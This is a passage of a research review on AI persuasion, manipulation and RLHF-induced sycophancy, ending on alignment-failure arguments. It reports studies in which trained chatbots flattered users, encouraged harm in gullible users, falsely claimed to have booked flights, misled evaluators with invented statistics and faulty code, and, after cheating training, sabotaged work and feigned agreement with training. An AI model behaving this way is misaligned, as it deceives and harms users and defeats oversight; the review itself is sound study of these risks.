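Only the first result is statistically significant. It shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat people without it, but not that the information made the difference. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two versions (p = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues corrected an error in the calculation (*Author Correction*, 2026). The personalised version raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% over the plain one, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), so the information may have helped a lot or not at all.

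In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of personalising the models. The first put the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, into the model's prompt. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party affiliation. One used this information to fine-tune the persuading model, and the other used it to train a reward model to choose the persuading model's replies. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

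| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing an open model's replies with a reward model | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

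No method of personalisation added as much as 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, a whole conversation had an effect of about 8 points with the basic prompt and about 11 with the prompt for facts and evidence.

The reward model in the fourth row uses another kind of knowledge about people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, instead of how much people would like it. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the gain averaged only 0.63 points. With the open models, then, knowing how people in general respond was more useful than knowing facts about the individual.

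One of the eight prompts told the model to use moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. This worked significantly less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

### Why AI persuades so well

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims passed fact-checking, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims were probably a by-product and not the cause of the added persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

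*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were prompted to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

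| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results did not improve significantly.

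The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and adjusting for the number of claims removed nearly all of the AI's advantage.

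The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts.

In a final experiment, the AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve.

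Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Participants were also paid for these conversations. The political ones lasted about 14 minutes, and few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about policy for that long.

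An AI also learns about people while it talks to them, so knowing the listener could still help it persuade despite these results. In the 2025 study, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. The AI may have done better because it could answer each person's objections, or because a conversation leaves room for more claims. The experiments on personalisation don't show which, since they varied only what the AI had been told in advance.

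### Argument, manipulation and false claims

An AI that persuades mainly by supplying information can still manipulate people, although this sounds more like education. Participants in the 2026 study were poor judges of the information they were given. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. A listener who gets 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has little chance to check them. An AI that exploits this bypasses the listener's judgement, even if every message looks like an argument, and it can do so without knowing the listener's values.

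*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested more familiar kinds of manipulation on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards with one-sided information, and others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive.

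In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. But with the explicit instructions, the model strengthened more people's existing views about investments and led more people to switch supplements than it did without them.

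Some tactics may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

An earlier trial with 233 people supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants made financial and emotional decisions with the help of a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden aim, or an AI with a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Both AIs with hidden aims swayed people's choices to a similar degree. Someone who wants to manipulate people with a chatbot may therefore need no expertise in psychology.

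### Better knowledge and easier targets

Most experiments have given AI only shallow knowledge of people. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers usually tell models to tailor their answers to a person's opinion or demographics. Demographics added little to Park and colleagues' predictions, which may explain why an AI's arguments barely improve when it is told only someone's age and party.

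Misjudging a person can make attempts to persuade them less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of written appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, while appeals tailored to a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a model often misjudges individuals, these failures could cancel out much of what it gains from correct guesses, so personalised persuasion might become more effective as predictions improve.

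Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points in the 2025 study. The average would be the same if everyone moved by that much or if 98 people in 100 didn't move and the other two moved by more than 21 points each. Nothing in the results suggests such an extreme split, but a manipulator would look for people with a particular weakness. Akbulut and colleagues suggest future research on highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people.

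A manipulator can also use knowledge of people to choose whom to approach. Experiments that assign people to conditions at random can't measure this advantage. Suppose a fraudster could predict how easily people are deceived about as well as the digital twins predicted people's answers, with a correlation of 0.20. If he approached the tenth of people he predicted to be most susceptible, about 17% of them would be among the most susceptible tenth of the population, compared with 10% if he chose at random. That improvement would be useful to someone who sends millions of messages. The calculation assumes that both predicted and real susceptibility follow a bell curve.

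Personal knowledge might matter more over repeated conversations, since an assistant that remembers its users learns more about them each day. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had neither. Repeated conversations changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. But personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. This matters for manipulation even if personal knowledge adds little to a single argument, because what people tell an assistant determines what it can learn about them. However, the trial lasted only five days, and its chatbots had no hidden aim.

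## Does training on people's approval teach an AI to manipulate?

Training on people's approval can teach an AI to manipulate them, even if nobody intends it. In most persuasion trials, researchers told the AI which position to argue for. Approval training can teach manipulation without such an instruction, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns high ratings. A reply can earn a high rating by being good or by making the rater believe that it is good, so the training rewards changing the rater's beliefs as well as giving good replies.

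The mildest result is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or unwise.

### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to raters who favour replies that agree with the user. A reward model trained on their choices scores agreement higher, and training the AI on those scores makes it agree more often. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, a small difference in score has a large effect on behaviour.

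Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the starting model would agree 30% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply over the correct one 55 times in 100, so it scores about 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.5, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 76% of the time. A model that starts out more accurate changes less. If it had agreed only 1% of the time at the start, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 7%.

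Training can also increase agreement when agreeing replies score lower on average than correct ones. Suppose every correct reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 4. Agreeing replies average only 0.4, and light training (β = 10) reduces agreement from 30% to 29%. Heavier training (β = 1) raises it to 50%, because the model learns to write the charming kind. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps favouring agreement were common, and that score gaps shifted models' behaviour in every configuration they tested.

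### When an AI can change what a person wants

A system that interacts with someone repeatedly can also gain by changing their tastes. Suppose a video app shows Maya one item on each of two evenings and asks her to rate it out of 10. At first she would give a documentary 6 and an angry political clip 4. After watching one clip, she would give any later clip 10 and any documentary 3.

| Plan | Rated as she watches | Rated by her original tastes | Rated by her final tastes |
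|---|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two clips | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 | 20 |

If the app maximises the ratings it collects, it will show the clips, even though Maya would have objected at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have this incentive. If the app planned only one evening ahead, it would choose the documentary, which would get a rating of 6 to the clips' 4. But planning less far ahead doesn't always prevent the problem. Clickbait gets attention at once and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

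Judging the clips by Maya's final tastes favours them even more, and would do so after a single evening. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Using Maya's original tastes would protect her, but this approach can also hold people to wishes they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot fitted to the original preferences of a man who endorses his unhealthy thoughts would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

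The table doesn't show whether the clips are manipulative. The same numbers could describe a good teacher giving Maya piano lessons that she disliked on the first evening and loved by the second. Choosing which of her tastes should count therefore requires a value judgment. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewarded influence people might not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use. The strictest objective allows the AI to act only if the person would prefer the result to having no AI, whichever tastes they might come to have. In several of the examples, this left the AI unable to do anything. The examples are toy problems, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

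### Singling out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simple training method produced much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play its users and give its replies a thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

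Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, it tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to claim it had booked the flight, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

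The researchers then made most users sensible. In the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. It still learned to tell the two groups apart when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Ordinary personalisation also uses cues about the user to predict which reply will please them.

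Average test scores are a poor way to detect such behaviour. If the targeted users make up 2% of all users, a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two of them, and a standard test may include none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to reward harmful replies. Their experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward harm. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply.

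### Convincing people without being correct

Experiments with real evaluators found a less extreme effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments and another on votes from LMArena, whose users also voted against refusals. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed its two easiest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code.

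The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after |
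|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, LMArena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. On the reading task, the trained models invented statistics or picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. They also contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to spot.

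The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits.

### Learned flattery and intended manipulation

Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model does. A model may flatter because training made flattering replies more likely. To manipulate intentionally, it would have to represent a person's false belief as a means to some goal and choose its reply for that reason. Both kinds of behaviour can bypass a person's judgement, so a model can manipulate people without intending to.

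Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It often described deceiving users for their own benefit, and in rare cases it was openly harmful. They draw no firm conclusion about intent. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and they suspect that training had taught this model to justify whatever earned a reward.

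Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Perhaps the RLHF model had no internal sign of deception, or perhaps it had one that the detector wasn't designed to pick up.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

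The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

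Before the release, several expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The standard tests looked good, though, and OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the checks before release tested for sycophancy, and the user trial was unlikely to catch it because the trial measured approval, which the new model was good at winning. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user figures look good. It described its account of the cause as an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

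Feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude carries a similar risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for conversations that could leave people less able to judge or act for themselves. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term, so training on such ratings could encourage more conversations of this kind.

### What flattery does to people

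People who consult a flattering AI about a quarrel come away more convinced that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

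They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read an imaginary conflict and a reply from an AI that either supported the person or found fault. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got the flattering AI differed from the rest on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imaginary conflict | Own conflict |
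|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured stated intentions and did not check whether anyone apologised. The experiment with imaginary conflicts also had no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the critical reply making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include an AI that presents several views without taking sides, and it links flattery to a change in how people experience other people.

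An AI can reinforce a mistake without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "three rising even numbers". If the chatbot offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, both examples fit the rule, but neither shows that the guess is too narrow. Ordinary GPT chatbots hindered discovery and raised people's confidence as much as chatbots told to confirm users' guesses. People did better with random examples that fitted the true rule, because some of these contradicted their guesses.

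### How sycophantic are current models?

Recent models do well on the older tests, but newer versions are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini, whose average sycophancy scores were 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically significant, and 3.0 was no better than 2.0.

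In a small trial, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found sycophancy rates at or near zero when models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered older sycophancy test questions. It concludes that these questions have become too easy to show differences between models. The questions are modelled on the tests that failed to detect the harmful chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so a score of zero is weak evidence of safety.

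*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average score of 1.60 and Opus 5 an average of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Both are good scores, but an average can hide a few bad conversations. If 2 in 100 conversations scored 10 and the rest scored about 1.43, the average would still be 1.60. A score may also differ between a model's chat app and its interface for programmers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two by putting the same questions to four models through both.

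### Better raters, later feedback and written principles

If raters reward mistakes they can't detect, better-informed raters should help. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators, but they provide indirect evidence. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers and were far less likely to mislead evaluators when wrong. However, many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Giving raters more time doesn't seem to be enough on its own. For one of the reading models, the reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and wrong answers still became more convincing.

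Another proposal is to ask people for feedback after they have seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping chatbots and simulated customers. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

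When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues also report that this second method gave better results with real participants, though they trained the chatbots on simulated feedback.

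The method works because the chatbot's sales talk can't change the television's resolution. It offers less protection when the AI changes the person giving the rating. For example, after two evenings of angry clips, Maya would look back and give them 20 points.

Written principles have a mixed record. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, in one version using a list of principles like a constitution. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. With filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training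 data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests.

Shapira and colleagues propose putting the principle into the reward. Their correction lowers the scores of agreeing replies just enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so a developer has to know which beliefs are false. This is easy for beliefs about antibiotics but much harder for beliefs about a quarrel between friends.

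## Will an AI that knows human values act on them, and can the knowledge make failures worse?

An AI can know what people value, and describe good behaviour accurately, without behaving well. A little further training can make it favour things it previously treated as harmful. The knowledge can also make some failures worse, because an error or an attacker can steer a system towards what people most hate only if the system represents what they hate. The risk depends on how likely such a reversal is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

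### Understanding a wish and granting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an early version of the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The device could grant this by hurling her out, because he forgot to specify that she should be alive and unhurt. The device also avoids any future in which he presses a Regret Button, but this safeguard fails when a burning beam kills him as he reaches for it.

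Today's language models rarely misunderstand people badly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4 generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they had thought.

Barnett separates three abilities. In the burning building, an AI understands the man's values if it can predict that he would be horrified to find his mother burned. It identifies his values in a usable form if people can ask it to rank the possible rescues and get an honest, sensible answer. It acts on his values if it fetches a ladder when it is in charge of the rescue. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a highly capable AI to lack the first ability, but argues that its researchers did expect the second to be difficult.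 He quotes a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". GPT-4 seemed to be approaching the second ability at about the level of an ordinary person, though Barnett did not claim that it had the third.

MIRI's researchers replied that the third ability was always the main difficulty. Rob Bensinger had made this point years earlier with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that developers have to give an AI its goal before it is clever enough to help them formulate it. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the AI will keep pursuing it even after it has worked out what they meant. They can't tell it to become friendly once it understands friendliness, because they would have to program that instruction correctly too.

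Yudkowsky added that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions, and greater complexity gives them more ways to get those preferences wrong.

One reader of the exchange suggested that language models make the target simple again, since a developer could write a short program that asks GPT what is good. A critic replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Others objected that the stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could share the system's knowledge and follow its reasoning.

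A built-in judge would be better than the stranger, but it might still fail if an AI searches through enough plans. Suppose it mistakenly gives top marks to only one harmful plan in 10,000. If a person shows it ten harmful plans, the chance of such a mistake is about 0.1%. If a powerful AI searches through ten million harmful plans, about 1,000 will get top marks, and an AI that looks only for high marks would have no reason to avoid them. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter on Barnett's post, accepts that current models care about people's preferences but doubts that more powerful ones will still do so when they optimise much harder.

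MIRI's position also has a weakness, since it's unclear what evidence would show that an AI cares about human values. Some commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. They argued that if developers can reliably train a model to flatter people less, that is some evidence about what drives its behaviour. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language abilities like GPT-4's so early, but denied that these abilities solved a major part of the problem.

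A year later Barnett restated his claim more narrowly. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, and that language models mostly don't behave that way. This version is persuasive for everyday requests. It also matters in practice because constitutions would be useless if models read every principle as literally as the Outcome Pump would. But it doesn't refute MIRI's main point. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot could give good advice, but it still encouraged harm in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

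### Narrow training that spreads

Experiments on emergent misalignment show how easily a model's behaviour can diverge from what it knows. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on computer code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Turner and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues got it by training GPT-4.1 on demonstrations of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring), after removing anything harmful from the data. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model which had learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to sabotage work and feign agreement with its training.

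The effects of training on one kind of harm seem to spread because the training changes something general inside the model. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that the researchers could add to produce the bad behaviour or remove to suppress it. They also showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject. But for the same amount of change to the model, learning to behave badly across subjects fits the training data better, so ordinary training tends to produce that result.

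Puri and Prakash tested whether the same thing happens to reward models. They fine-tuned each of two leading open models on 1,000 pairs of replies from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful reply marked as better. As a control, they trained another version on pairs of sound medical replies, with the more polite one marked as better. The table covers some of the eight fields they tested and shows how often the model built on Llama then scored the harmful reply higher.

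| Field of advice | Before training | Trained on politeness | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |

In the seven fields each version was not trained on, the medical version preferred the harmful reply 86% of the time and the financial version 97%. This is hard to explain unless the reward model already had a general concept of harmful advice. If it had treated bad medical advice and bad legal advice as unrelated, training on 1,000 medical examples would have had little effect on how it scored legal advice.

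The internal changes fit this explanation. A reward model turns a reply into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the score depends on the angle between that arrow and a single scoring direction. For example, if an arrow at 88° to the scoring direction scores 3.5 and one at 90° scores 0, swapping the arrows swaps their scores. Training reduced the angle between the arrows for sound and harmful replies from about 28° to about 4°, so a small turn was enough to reverse which scored higher. Training on politeness also brought the arrows together, but only training on harmful advice moved those for harmful replies closer to the scoring direction than those for sound replies. The scoring direction hardly moved.

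The reversal was less complete outside advice. On eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work, the medical version preferred the harmful reply in 17% of comparisons and the financial version in 37%. On a question about a husband, the figures were 69% and 90%, but on one about being ruler of the world they were 1% and 18%. The preferences of ordinary language models were also harder to reverse. When Puri and Prakash trained the Llama chatbot on the same pairs with DPO, it assigned a higher probability to the harmful reply in 67% to 71% of comparisons, up from 25%. Yet they found no misaligned answers among 800 that DPO-trained models wrote to the open-ended questions, so changing which reply a model rates as likelier doesn't always change what it writes.

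These results partly support both sides of the dispute. The original reward models never preferred the harmful advice, which supports Barnett's view that a usable judge of good and bad outcomes now exists. But 1,000 examples were enough to make the same models recommend harm, so their knowledge did not prevent it.

### Why a nearly right model could be worse than none

Most accounts of AI going wrong involve a system that is indifferent to people. The usual example is a "paperclip maximiser", which is designed to make as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone to use their atoms. Such an AI has no reason to make people suffer as an end in itself. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk that an AI does something worse than quickly killing everyone. He argues that developers should keep their designs far from any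 that could cause such an outcome.

Knowledge of human values can make failures worse because a small error can turn a goal into its opposite. Suppose an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, V, which assigns 100 to a flourishing world, 0 to an empty one and −100 to one full of torment. An AI that maximises V aims for the flourishing world, but if a single error reverses the sign, it maximises −V and aims for the world full of torment. A paperclip maximiser with the same error would only try to get rid of paperclips, because its goal doesn't include any representation of torment.

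Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose the intended outcome scores 100, an empty world 0, and a world of torment −100. If the probability of a reversal is q, the expected value of building the AI is 100(1 − q) − 100q, which is better than an empty world when q is below 1/2. But if the world of torment scores −1,000,000, a reversal probability of about 1 in 10,000 cancels the benefit.

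An enemy could exploit the same information without reversing anything. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI cares about V and might give in to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the world that V ranks lowest. Someone who wanted to extort a paperclip maximiser would threaten its paperclips and have no reason to hurt people.

One possible safeguard is to add a decoy term, W, to the AI's goal, so that it regards some harmless object, such as a sheet of paper with a particular code written on it, as the worst thing in existence. If the sign of its goal were reversed, the AI would then fill the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. An AI that was working properly would notice that nobody would ever make such sheets if W were not in its goal, so it would have a reason to remove W from any successor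 it built. He suggests that the decoy might last if it were something that would happen occasionally anyway, but he prefers that early systems never represent human values in full.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the risk of large-scale suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, calls these cases near misses, meaning attempts at alignment that fall just short. A near miss can happen without a reversed sign, as in his example of people asking an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures when its idea of a happy mind is slightly off. The AI then creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. A paperclip maximiser would not have set out to create minds.

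He also gives examples from ordinary life. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether an email warning about hackers was genuine. A member of the IT staff meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account. If the staff member had typed gibberish, the mistake would have been harmless. Freeing captive birds out of mercy shows the other kind of near miss. Some Buddhist groups order birds from dealers to release, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. Hunters wouldn't trap birds for this purpose if nobody cared about them.

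Tomasik argues that an AI designed to minimise suffering could increase it on average, even if its goal had only a small chance of being reversed. Let M be the greatest amount of suffering that anyone could create, and suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of it. If the AI succeeded, it could remove at most that millionth. If it had a probability p of maximising suffering instead, it would produce p × M on average, which is more than the original amount whenever p is greater than one in a million. Someone who wants to create something rare, such as happiness, doesn't face the same imbalance, because the world has little of it to lose.

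The figure of one millionth is illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the future would otherwise contain a hundredth of the possible suffering, the threshold for p rises to 1%. Tomasik draws no firm conclusion. He suspects that concern about suffering does good overall, at least among people who can study such problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to build that concern into a powerful AI.

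Tomasik's argument also implies that partial progress in alignment could increase this particular risk. A near miss would be almost impossible if nobody tried to teach an AI human values, and impossible if everyone succeeded perfectly, so the risk peaks somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on. Tomasik doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall than indifference, because an indifferent AI might also cause suffering. For example, a paperclip maximiser might simulate people in agony if the simulations were useful to it, whereas an AI with roughly human values might refuse.

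### OpenAI's reversed reward

A reversal of this kind happened in a small experiment. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. According to their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people chose the best of four continuations, and they trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices. As in later RLHF, a KL penalty kept the model's output close to ordinary language.

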